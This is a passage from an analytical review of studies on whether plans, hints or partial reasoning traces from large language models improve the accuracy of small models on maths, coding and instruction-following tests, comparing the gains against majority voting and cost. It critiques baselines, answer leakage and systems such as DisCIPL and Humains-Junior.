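A small model can also improve its score without a larger one through majority voting, in which it answers the same question several times and returns its most frequent answer. Lee and colleagues measured both voting and planning with EXAONE-3.5-2.4B on MATH-500, but reported the results in separate tables and did not compare them. The costs below include only API charges and are given per million problems.

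| Method | Accuracy | API cost |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE, one answer | 52.8% | none |
| EXAONE, majority vote | 65.2% | none |
| EXAONE with GPT-4o-mini's plans, majority vote | 56.8% | $101 |
| EXAONE, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers | 52.2% | $769 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one answer | 73.8% | $355 |
| GPT-4o-mini with its own plans | 75.6% | $435 |

With a plan for every problem, EXAONE scored 56.8%. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.6% when it carried out its own plans. Since the plans were good enough for a much higher score, most of the 19-point difference must come from EXAONE's weaker execution. Using the large model as a checker was even less successful. It cost more than twice as much as having GPT-4o-mini solve the problems, and EXAONE did no better than it had with a single answer.

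EXAONE solved 42 more problems by voting without plans than by voting with them. It's unclear how much of this gap the plans caused, because the paper doesn't report the number of answers in either vote. Lee and colleagues found eight answers effective in many of their experiments. If both votes used eight, the plans lowered EXAONE's accuracy by 8.4 points, possibly because all eight answers followed the same plan, so a misleading plan could make the whole vote wrong. If the vote with plans used fewer answers, the plans may have helped a little, since EXAONE scores 52.8% with one answer.

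Under either reading, unaided voting was more accurate and had no API cost, though it needed several times as much local computing as a single answer. The experiments with the Llama models don't include voting, so their gains of 10 and 11 points show that a plan is better than one unaided attempt, but not whether it is better than several.

EXAONE gained more when it received plans for only some problems. In a simplified version of COPE, it wrote its own one-sentence goals, voted among the answers it produced from them, and received a guideline from GPT-4o-mini only when those answers disagreed too much. EXAONE wrote every answer and scored 71.8%, two points below GPT-4o-mini. This score reflects voting, goals and selective planning together, so it doesn't show how much the plans alone helped.

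### Newer small models

Small models have improved so much that these results may no longer apply. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. With a majority vote over 16 answers, it scored 94.8% on GSM8K and 96.0% on MATH-500. GPT-4o-mini, the planner in Lee and colleagues' experiments, scored 73.8% on MATH-500 with one answer. With the vote, Qwen3-4B missed only 20 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, so a plan could not repeat a 10-point gain on that test.

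Wang and Zhang also told Qwen3-4B to analyse each problem and form a plan before solving it, but this made almost no difference. Its score rose by 0.4 points on MATH-500, fell by 0.2 on GSM8K and stayed at 60.0% on AIME 2025. The older Qwen2.5-7B also stayed within a point of its earlier scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, though it solved two more of the 30 AIME problems. These models wrote their own plans, so a stronger planner could still help, especially on AIME, where even Qwen3-4B missed 40% of the problems.

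There is little evidence on how much plans alone help in hard contests. Sonnet's plans raised LLaDA's score on AIME 2024 from 0% to 3.3%, which is one problem out of 30. St Sauver concludes that a plan in words can help a model organise its work but can't supply mathematical ability the model lacks.

Hossain, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *HintMR*. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, broke each problem into about 8 to 14 instructions, which the small model received one at a time. The researchers call these instructions hints, but this report's term for them is an outline of steps. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

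| Test | One answer | Vote over eight answers | With GPT-5.2's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (74 problems) | 64.9% | 70.3% | 82.4% |
| AIME 2024 (29 problems) | 20.7% | 20.7% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025 (15 problems) | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |

Here guidance did better than voting, and the small model generated far fewer tokens. On AIME 2024, the guided answers averaged about 780 tokens, compared with 7,670 for all eight answers in the vote.

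However, GPT-5.2 wrote its instructions for MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with access to the full reference solutions, which a planner would not have in ordinary use, and the procedure included human checks and corrections. The results are therefore closer to the most that guidance can do than to the gain a user could expect on a new problem. For AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 had only the final answers, and the benefit nearly vanished. Across the four small models in the main comparison, the number of correct answers rose from 5 to 8 out of 60. In eight repeated runs with a fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek model, the average score on AIME 2025 fell from 9.2% without instructions to 8.3% with them. The missing solutions are only one possible cause, because AIME 2025 may also be harder for these models.

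The unaided scores are also suspiciously low. *AgentMath* (2025) lists the same DeepSeek model at 55.0% on AIME 2024 and 39.7% on AIME 2025, without tools or guidance. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, its unaided answers averaged about 900 tokens, and a reasoning model usually needs far more for a contest problem. If 55.0% is the fairer baseline, the gain on AIME 2024 shrinks from 48 points to 14, or about four problems. On AIME 2025, the guided model scored only half what it apparently scores unaided when it can reason at length.

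Two other studies of small reasoning models had mixed results. In *Tandem* (2026), 200 tokens of guidance from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model raised a 7-billion-parameter one well above its unaided score on MATH. Making the guidance longer sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted strategies from human and model solutions to competition problems and gave them, one at a time, to Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Strategies that appeared often in correct solutions did not necessarily make these models more accurate. In one AIME-level example, a strategy from a human solution and one from a model's solution each failed alone but worked together.

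*Hawkeye* (2025) reports that a small model kept up with a large one, but the small model had more than a plan. The large model wrote a condensed version of its reasoning, which the small model expanded into a full response. The paper reports comparable or better quality on tests including GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, with 50% to 70% fewer reasoning tokens. Because the large model had already done much of the problem-solving, the result is weak evidence of whether a small model can carry out a plan.

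### When the plan is known to be correct

Weak execution limits some much more capable models too. In an October 2026 experiment, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gave three models the same sketch of a correct proof, at most 25 words long, for each of 38 olympiad problems. Each model made 114 attempts, three per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable proof in 109 of them (96%), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 88 (77%) and Muse Spark 1.2 in 58 (51%).

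The choice of proof made a smaller difference. When the researchers replaced the sketches with sketches of a different valid proof for each problem, Muse Spark's total rose to 66 and GPT-5.5's to 111, while Opus's fell to 82.

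## What in the plan does the work, and when does a plan do harm?

On grade-school problems, leaked answers explain only a small part of the gains from planning. If they explained most of the gains, the small model would be contributing very little. On harder problems, effective help often includes some of the working, and a bad plan can make a small model perform worse than it would with no plan.

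### Leaked answers

To measure how often the plans leaked the answer, St Sauver searched all 1,319 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's GSM8K plans for the correct final number. LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model, executed the plans, writing at most 128 tokens per answer.

| Final answer in the plan? | Plans | LLaDA's score |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,022 | 80.1% |
| Yes, but the same number is in the question | 85 | 83.5% |
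| Yes, and only in the plan | 212 | 88.7% |

The plans contained the answer to 16% of the problems, and LLaDA did best on those. On the other 1,022 problems, it scored 80.1%. St Sauver compares this with an unaided score of 75.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, but the 75.6% comes from a run with answers of up to 256 tokens. At 128 tokens, LLaDA scored 69.0% unaided, so the gain from plans that didn't contain the answer was about 11 points, compared with 13 for all the plans together. This comparison is rough, because the 1,022 problems may be easier or harder than the rest.

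St Sauver estimates that leakage added at most 1.4 points to the overall score, based on multiplying the share of problems with leaked answers (16%) by the 8.6-point difference between scores with and without a leak. This is a reasonable estimate but not a true maximum, because leakage would add more if those 212 problems were harder than average. Searching for the final number also misses plans that give most of the solution but not the answer, such as the gold-coins plan, which supplied the expression 7x + 53.

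The risk is greater when the planner solves the whole problem before writing the plan. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that does this, but a separate step then extracts the method and drops the solution's details.

### Wrong, scrambled and number-free plans

St Sauver also changed the plans in various ways and gave them to LLaDA on GSM8K.

| Plan given to LLaDA | Score | Change from no plan |
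|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3% | −16.3 |
| Plan for a different problem | 71.0% | −4.6 |
| Right strategy, altered numbers | 74.5% | −1.1 |
| No plan | 75.6% | – |
| Random tokens | 78.2% | +2.6 |
| Real plan with its words shuffled | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| Real plan | 86.9% | +11.3 |

A plan with the wrong strategy reduced the number of problems LLaDA solved by about 215, far more than an irrelevant plan did. LLaDA evidently follows the approach it is given, even when it could have solved the problem without it.

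St Sauver concludes from the small drop of 1.1 points with altered numbers that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy and ignores its values. LLaDA can't have been copying the values blindly, or its score would have collapsed. But it scored 12.4 points lower with altered numbers than with the real plan, which erased the entire benefit of a correct strategy.

Another of St Sauver's results helps explain this. Plans that gave a strategy in one or two sentences, without numbers, raised LLaDA's score to 85.7%, nearly as high as the 87.2% for the standard plans in the same run. So LLaDA doesn't need numbers from the planner, though wrong ones do harm. This result is also the best evidence against leakage, because a plan with no numbers can't contain the answer to a GSM8K problem. Plans that listed only key facts and pitfalls did just as well, at 86.0%. On these easy problems, either the approach or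 the relevant facts seem to be enough.

Part of the gain did not depend on the plan's meaning. Random tokens added 2.6 points, which St Sauver attributes to the extra context. Shuffled plans added 4.4, but they kept all the original words and numbers, including any leaked answers. The remaining 6.9 points, about three-fifths of the total, depended on word order. Giving LLaDA more computation instead of a plan helped less. Doubling the number of steps in which it fills in its answer added 3.7 points on GSM8K and subtracted 1.4 on MATH-500. All these tests used LLaDA, so the shares may differ for models that write one token at a time.

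Longer plans generally helped more. On GSM8K, plans limited to 25 tokens raised the score by 3.9 points, those limited to 50 by 7.4, and those limited to 100 by 11.6, after which the score levelled off. On Countdown, a number puzzle, plans of 25 or 50 tokens slightly lowered the score, while plans of 150 tokens raised it by 20.4 points. St Sauver suggests that short plans leave out the intermediate values that Countdown requires. But a plan that includes those values for a puzzle with three numbers is close to a full solution, and the leakage check covered only GSM8K.

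### How far a longer hint helps

Researchers can test more directly how much help a small model needs by giving it hints, because they can cut off the large model's solution at any point. Dong and colleagues gave three small Llama models the beginnings of solutions by Llama-3.3-70B, which solves 98% of GSM8K problems on its own. The table shows the small models' scores on 776 problems.

| Share of the solution given | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
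|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |

Scores rose almost steadily with the length of the hint, as would be expected if each step the large model completes leaves one fewer for the small model to get wrong. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that a single early insight produces all of the improvement.

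The same text helped the three models in different ways. The first 40% of the solution raised the 1B model's score by 9.3 points, and the next 50% raised it by another 23.9. For the 8B model, the two gains were 5.0 and 5.4 points. About half of the 8B model's gain came from being started in the right direction, while the 1B model mostly needed the large model to do the calculations.

Even with nine-tenths of a solution in its prompt, the 1B model got 24% of the problems wrong and scored slightly below the 3B model working alone. A hint that long will often contain the final answer or leave only one calculation to do. The 1B model started furthest behind the large model but closed only about 60% of the gap, while the two bigger models closed about 80% of theirs.

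In programming, the start of a solution helps less. Dong and colleagues found no reliable gain for the 3B model on two sets of coding problems until the hint reached about 40% of the program. This may be because programs often open with routine lines that reveal little about the method. A plan can name the algorithm immediately. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Sonnet's strategy plans raised LLaDA's score from 37.2% to 50.0%, but they raised the score of the conventional Llama 3.1 8B by only 1.3 points, or about two problems.

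### Reasoning traces before and after the answer appears

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether a partial reasoning trace is useful before it reveals the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three stronger open models to four weaker ones. With a complete trace, the weaker models did almost as well as the model that wrote it. The average gap on AIME problems was 0.17 points, although the smallest of the weaker models, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only 16% of them alone. Since a complete trace normally contains the answer, copying alone could explain this result.

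The researchers cut each trace into ten parts and revealed them to the weaker model one at a time. When the model had to answer immediately after each part, 94.5% of its first correct answers on AIME problems came only once the answer had appeared in the trace. When it could continue reasoning before answering, 88.1% of its first correct answers came before that point.

This difference explains the apparent conflict with *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* by Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They let the weaker model continue the reasoning, and found that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace was enough to raise the weaker model's AIME score markedly. The opening of a trace gives a model something to build on, which helps little if the model has to answer at once. Using a plan is like continuing a trace, because the executor always has to work out the solution itself.

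An AIME problem from 1989 illustrates how an early insight can help without giving the answer away. It asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the problem becomes easy with the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

Setting n = 28 gives 784 + 84 + 1 = 869. Finding the identity is most of the difficulty, even though it doesn't contain the number 869.

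The opening of a reasoning trace often gives a weaker model partial working as well as ideas. Cheng and colleagues looked at 494 AIME cases in which a weaker model couldn't solve a problem alone but succeeded after reading part of a trace that hadn't yet stated the answer. In 48% of them, the useful content was an approach, such as a good equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In 47%, it was partial working, such as a derived constraint or an intermediate result. Another language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. A plan limited to strategy would leave out the partial working.

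Cheng and colleagues also used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who has which attribute. Each answer has many separate parts, so a trace can reveal it gradually. When the weaker models had to answer at once, they typically needed to see 83% of the parts before they first got a whole puzzle right, compared with 38% when they could keep reasoning.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, are much less optimistic that guidance helps with problems beyond a model's own ability. They selected problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, then started its reasoning with 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace. On the math problems that all ten models tested this way had failed, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. On the problems each model had itself failed, the highest score was 35.0%. Coding scores reached 47.3%, but most of the guiding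 text there already contained the answers.

These findings are compatible with the other two studies because the studies measure different things. Cheng and colleagues' 88% counts only problems that the weaker model got right at some stage, so it measures when the help worked, not how often. Bachmann and colleagues report scores for the whole AIME set, including problems that the weaker model sometimes solves by itself, while Li and Goyal kept only the hardest cases. Partial guidance seems to help a small model regularly solve problems it already solves occasionally, but it seems much less reliable on problems the model almost never solves.

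### Weak planners and poor matches

A plan's value also depends on who writes it. St Sauver kept LLaDA as the executor and changed the planner.

| Planner | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 35.8% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 30.0% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0% | 31.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 34.4% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 41.8% | 31.2% |

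Both Llama planners lowered the score on every test. St Sauver describes this as a sharp threshold between Llama 8B and Haiku, and suggests it explains why small conventional models failed as planners for diffusion models in *Planner and Executor* (2025). No planner between those two was tested, so the drop-off could be gradual. Where it occurs also depends on the task and the executor. On MATH-500, Haiku's plans lowered LLaDA's score but raised Llama 8B's.

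A planner that solves problems better than the executor does not necessarily help it. Llama 8B scores 82.0% on GSM8K by itself and LLaDA scores 75.6%, but Llama's plans made LLaDA slightly worse.

A stronger executor may not make up for a weak planner. In *PEAR* (2025), a test of agents that use software tools, the planner affected success more than the executor did. The system succeeded about 30% of the time when Gemini 2.0 Flash planned, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. It succeeded about 50% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and Gemini 2.0 Flash executed.

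The strongest available model may not be the best planner. *DCAS* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, using each to plan for a 30-billion-parameter executor in a command-line agent. The system scored 57.8% with Sonnet's plans and 54.2% to 56.0% with Opus's. The paper suggests two possible reasons, without testing them. Opus may write plans that assume a more capable executor, or the surrounding software may suit Sonnet's style better.

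Reasoning traces show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models and gave progressively longer parts of them to two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They ranked the 12 models by how often the weak models then answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems itself, 81%, but ranked 11th, while OpenReasoning-32B solved only 58% and ranked second.

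The ranking stayed broadly the same when the researchers removed every part that contained the correct answer, so leaked answers don't explain it. The researchers suggest that strong models skip steps that a weak model needs. Spelling those steps out can make a trace much longer. OpenReasoning-32B's traces averaged 5,716 tokens, about eight times as many as those of Gemma-3-12B, which came seventh.

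In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation*, Chong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the match between planner and executor matters in programming too. Their agents write code for graphics chips and improve it over several rounds. The researchers froze the code at each round so that they could change only the plan. Plans from strong models helped weaker models more than the weaker models' own plans did, and the benefit was greater when both models came from the same family, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

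Explicit planning helped only when the planner could see feedback on the current code, such as error reports and speed measurements. Without feedback, planning lowered the success rate. Feedback about other programs also did harm, for both strong and weak models. A GSM8K question contains everything the planner needs, but in longer tasks the planner also has to know how the work is going.

### Right answers that turn wrong

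An average gain can hide many individual losses. The counts below, calculated from St Sauver's percentages, show what happened when LLaDA received Sonnet's plans.

| Test | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 230 of 322 | 77 of 997 |
| MATH-500 | 69 of 321 | 39 of 179 |
| Countdown | 58 of 207 | 27 of 49 |

On Countdown, LLaDA with plans failed more than half of the puzzles it had solved alone, but it solved twice as many that it had previously failed. On GSM8K, if Sonnet had supplied plans only for the problems that LLaDA got wrong alone, the score would have been 93.0% instead of 87.2%. A real system can't know in advance which problems those are, but the 5.8-point difference makes them worth trying to predict.

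Random variation probably explains few of the 77 losses on GSM8K, since LLaDA's unaided score varied by only about two problems between runs. St Sauver examined the 169 problems that LLaDA failed with a plan and found that only 27 had a misleading one, so at least 50 of the 77 losses happened with a plan that St Sauver judged sound. These plans may have replaced a method LLaDA could carry out with one it couldn't, which would fit Liang and colleagues' finding that strategies from correct solutions don't always help.

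Executors are also poor at ignoring bad plans. None of the 169 failures came from LLaDA disregarding its plan. St Sauver found that good plans, bad plans and even random tokens all received a disproportionate share of LLaDA's attention at the start.

More capable reasoning models are not reliably better at recovering from irrelevant text in their reasoning. Li and Goyal took problems that a model always solved and inserted a passage from the model's work on a different question into its reasoning. On math problems that all 15 of their models had solved in every attempt, the average score fell from 100% to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at math, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. This test is harder than giving the model a bad plan, because the distracting text appears to be the model's own thinking.

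Incomplete plans can be harmful too. *From Plan to Action* (2026) removed one phase at a time from a standard plan for coding agents that repair software. Agents did worse with a poor, incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, because it submitted faulty repairs that it would otherwise have caught. Some shortened plans let agents fix problems they had previously failed to fix, so the standard plan wasn't ideal for every case.

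### What the small model still has to do

St Sauver sorted the 169 GSM8K failures by hand:

| Cause of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mistake under a sound plan | 100 | 59% |
| Right answer in the wrong format | 31 | 18% |
| Misleading plan | 27 | 16% |
| No answer found in the output | 11 | 7% |

Correcting every arithmetic error would raise the score by up to 7.6 points, to about 95%, while replacing every misleading plan would add at most 2 points. So once the planner is as good as Sonnet, LLaDA would probably gain more on this test from a calculator than from a better planner.

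A step that looks routine to a person can be the hardest one for a model. In one AIME problem, Aya walks 9 kilometres at two different speeds, with a coffee shop stop of the same length on each trip. Bachmann and colleagues measured a small Qwen2.5 model's chance of finishing correctly from successive points in a correct solution. Setting up the equations and finding the walking speed barely improved its chances. The model had difficulty with the next step, substituting the speed into an equation to find the length of the stop. A planner would probably explain the equations and leave that substitution to the executor.

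*Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, on about 220 questions where the larger model was far more reliable. Gemini 3 Pro described how the two models' reasoning differed, and the researchers grouped these descriptions by topic. Gemini had the correct answers, so hindsight may have influenced its explanations.

The larger models' most common advantage was in handling constraints. They were better at identifying the conditions a solution must meet, rewriting those conditions in a usable form, and checking their steps against them. In programming, they were also better at tracking how values change as a program runs and at producing output in exactly the required format.

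A plan can name a method, turn a story into an equation and list the conditions, all of which the small model may be able to use but fail to find. The executor tracks values, does the arithmetic and formats the answer as it writes, after the planner has finished. Constraints involve both the planner and the executor. In the gold-coins problem, the plan could include the condition that the total must be at least 201, but the executor still had to reject 21 coins per bag, which gives exactly 200, and move on to 29.

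## Do plans help small models follow instructions?

A plan can make a small model much better at following instructions if the plan is a program that software enforces. There is far less evidence that a plan in ordinary prose does the same.

### What an instruction-following test measures

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the examples of writing exactly four paragraphs and using the word "delicious" at least three times. Each prompt has one to three constraints, which a short program checks. Researchers report the share of individual constraints that a model meets and, as a stricter score, the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint.

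The stricter score falls quickly as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 73% of the time when there are three and 35% of the time when there are ten. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) describes an extension of IFEval with up to ten constraints per prompt.

Suppose a prompt asks for four paragraphs totaling 100 to 150 words, with "delicious" used at least three times. A plan could list these steps for the small model: write about 30 words per paragraph, use "delicious" once in each of the first three, and count everything before finishing. This turns the requirements into ordered steps and a checklist. But the prompt already states every requirement, whereas a plan for a math problem can supply an idea that the small model would have missed. The small model also still has to do the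 counting.

Running a small model on IFEval with and without a larger model's plans would test whether the plans help it follow instructions. Lee and colleagues and St Sauver made this comparison in mathematics, but few, if any, published studies have made it for instruction following. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* compares Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with and without reasoning, but each model does its own reasoning. The experiment should also include reworded prompts. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), the top model on IFEval scored 92.1% on the original prompts but only 71.0% when it had to succeed on all ten versions of each one.

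The closest studies use other tests, and most combine planning with something else, such as enforcement by software, extra training or a cascade.

### DisCIPL: a plan written as a program

The largest gains come from DisCIPL, a system developed mainly at MIT. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the planner and Llama-3.2-1B as the executor. One task asks for an 18-word sentence whose fourth, eighth and eleventh words are "Glasgow", "in" and "and". DisCIPL handles it as follows:

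1. GPT-4o writes a Python program that divides the sentence into four steps, ending at "Glasgow", "in", "and" and the 18th word.
2. Parallel copies of Llama each start a draft. The program counts the words and puts the required ones in place.
3. After each step, the software gives every draft a weight according to how natural its text is. "The students at Glasgow" gets a higher weight than "The big brown Glasgow".
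4. When a few drafts hold most of the weight, the software drops weak drafts and copies strong ones in their place.
5. Another part of the program checks the finished sentences against the constraints.

This procedure is called sequential Monte Carlo. To decide when to replace drafts, the software calculates

effective number of drafts = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + ... + w_N²)

where w₁ to w_N are the weights of the N drafts and add up to 1. With 32 equally good drafts the result is 32, and with all the weight on one draft it is 1. The software replaces drafts when the result falls below a set threshold.

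When a plan is written in prose, the small model has to read an instruction such as "use exactly 18 words", remember it and count correctly. In DisCIPL, ordinary code does the counting and can block any token that would break a rule, so the small model only chooses among the permitted continuations. If the program is correct, the text will meet the constraint. However, the approach works only for rules that code can express, which excludes requests such as "be tactful". It also requires access to the small model's probabilities for each next token, so it suits open models better than commercial ones.

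### DisCIPL against GPT-4o and o1

The researchers tested DisCIPL on sentences and paragraphs from COLLIE, a set of constrained writing tasks, and on four puzzles of their own. The puzzles were to write a poem of eight lines with eight words each, a grant proposal on elephant conservation that avoids 17 obvious words, a priced list of brownie ingredients, and an itinerary for Singapore. The table shows the share of texts that met every constraint.

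| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| Llama-1B, GPT-4o's program checks finished texts only | 11% | 79% | 25% |
| Llama-1B, GPT-4o's program steers each step | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| Llama-1B, researchers' own program steers each step | 94% | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| o1 alone | 95% | 99% | 82% |

On sentence tasks, nearly all of the gain came from steering Llama as it wrote, since checking finished sentences raised the pass rate only from 4% to 11%. GPT-4o could also write programs for rules that it couldn't reliably follow itself. Asked to write a sentence with an exact number of characters, GPT-4o succeeded 7% of the time, while Llama succeeded 84% of the time when guided by GPT-4o's programs.

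That comparison favors DisCIPL, which chooses from up to 32 weighted drafts, while GPT-4o's score is the average of all its attempts. If GPT-4o had an independent 7% chance of writing a valid sentence on each attempt, 32 attempts would produce at least one about 90% of the time, and a checking program could find it.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better than DisCIPL on all three sets and passed about twice as often on the puzzles. With programs written by the researchers instead of GPT-4o, Llama's puzzle score rose to 70%, so much of the shortfall comes from the quality of GPT-4o's programs. After three attempts to fix errors, 18% of the puzzle runs still ended in a program failure. One faulty program let Llama write a sentence of exactly 102 characters and then forced it to add a full stop, making 103. Another checked whether a sentence ended in "Oxford" but converted each new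 word to lower case before comparing it, so it never found a match.

Scores also varied widely around the puzzle average. GPT-4o's programs raised Llama's pass rate on the poem from 0% to 70%, while GPT-4o alone passed 1% of the time. On the grant proposal, DisCIPL passed 20% of the time and GPT-4o alone passed 98%. GPT-4o also beat DisCIPL, 96% to 53%, on sentences that only had to include three given words. The individual puzzle scores are rough because DisCIPL ran only ten times per puzzle, but a program isn't worth writing for constraints that the large model already handles well.

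GPT-4o-mini also rated DisCIPL's sentences as less coherent, giving them an average of 5.7 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for o1's and 9.1 for GPT-4o's. A text can pass every check and still fail at its purpose. For example, one valid list of brownie ingredients came to $13.25, under the $18 limit, but left out flour.

In December 2025, MIT EECS's *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* reported that DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and its cost 80.2% lower. At equal prices per token, shorter reasoning would save only about 40%, so much of the saving probably comes from GPT-4o's lower price. DisCIPL fails more often than o1, so if the 80.2% saving applied to the puzzles, its cost per valid text would be only about 61% lower. The article also says that DisCIPL's coherence was similar to o1's and that GPT-4o struggled with grant proposals, but neither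 claim matches the paper's scores.

The reported saving is relative to o1. On short texts like these, DisCIPL is more accurate than its planner, GPT-4o, but probably costs more than using GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o needs about 25 tokens to write an 18-word sentence but several hundred to write a program, and it must first read a long programming tutorial.

### Humains-Junior: a fixed scaffold with fine-tuning

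Humains-Junior is a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a company that sells AI agents. Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) report in *Humains-Junior* that the model matches GPT-4o on FACTS Grounding, a test in which a model must answer questions using only a supplied document. Three large models judge whether the document supports each answer.

The company fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on 300 million tokens from customer-service conversations, in which larger models had followed a "scaffold", the company's term for a fixed set of reasoning instructions. The scaffold instructs the model to analyse the question and the document before responding, to notice where its own knowledge conflicts with the document, and to rely on the document. It is a general procedure used for every question, not a plan that a larger model writes for each task.

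In one example, a parent asks for the best co-sleeping crib, and the document is a review that lists ten cribs without naming a winner. Without the scaffold, Humains-Junior recommends a particular crib as the best. With the scaffold, its answer is that the review names no overall winner and that the choice depends on the family's needs.

The researchers tested the scaffold and the fine-tuning separately on Phi, and tried the scaffold alone on several larger models.

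| Model | Questions | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 500 | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Humains-Junior (fine-tuned Phi) | 500 | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 67.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 73.5% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 88.3% | 93.3% |

The scaffold alone raised Phi's score by 3.5 points, which could be chance, and fine-tuning alone did nothing. Together they added 17.7 points. Yaron and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to carry out the procedure and added no relevant knowledge. On this account, the untrained model's problem was that it couldn't reliably follow the scaffold's instructions.

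GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 67.3% to 62.3% with the scaffold alone. The researchers also attribute this drop to poor compliance. With only 100 questions, a 5-point drop is weak evidence of harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit. The larger gain for GPT-4o is also uncertain. Its prompt contained three worked examples, compared with one in Phi's, and the paper reports GPT-4o's unaided score on the first 100 questions as 73.5% in one place and 78% in another.

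Without the scaffold, GPT-4o scored 73.5% on the same 500 questions, 0.8 points above Humains-Junior. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.1 points in Humains-Junior's favour to 4.7 in GPT-4o's. The result depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4o led by 12.6 points when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge, but trailed by 8.6 when GPT-4o itself judged the answers, including its own. The scores were also no longer close when both models had the scaffold. On the first 100 questions, Humains-Junior scored about 75% and GPT-4o 85.3%.

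At October 2025 prices, a request with 500 tokens in and 500 out cost $0.00033 on Phi and $0.00625 on GPT-4o, a 19-fold difference that excludes the cost of fine-tuning. Running the model on rented hardware can erase the saving. The researchers calculate that a rented Nvidia A100 chip serving one user at a time costs $0.0226 per request, over three times GPT-4o's price. Serving 8 to 16 users at once reduces this to about $0.0020.

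### Open-ended questions on MT-Bench

MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, has no fixed answers to vote on or constraints to check. Lee and colleagues compared responses from COPE, their cascade with plans, to those from the large model. COPE won 36.9% of the comparisons, tied 28.1% and lost 35.0%, and the paid API cost fell 29%, from 225 to 160.

These percentages fit 59 wins, 45 ties and 56 losses in 160 comparisons. Three more wins than losses is no evidence that COPE is better, because with so few comparisons the true difference between its win and loss rates could be anywhere from about 11 percentage points in the large model's favour to 15 in COPE's.

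Since the small model's answers can't vote on an open-ended question, COPE uses perplexity to decide when to call for help. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log P₁ + log P₂ + ... + log P_n] )

P₁ to P_n are the probabilities the model gave the n tokens. If it gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. COPE accepts low-perplexity answers from the small model, but a fluent answer can still ignore part of a request. Lee and colleagues warn that their confidence signals are not calibrated estimates of correctness. Like COPE's other scores, this result doesn't separate the effect of the plans from that of the cascade.

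### Following a plan is also instruction following

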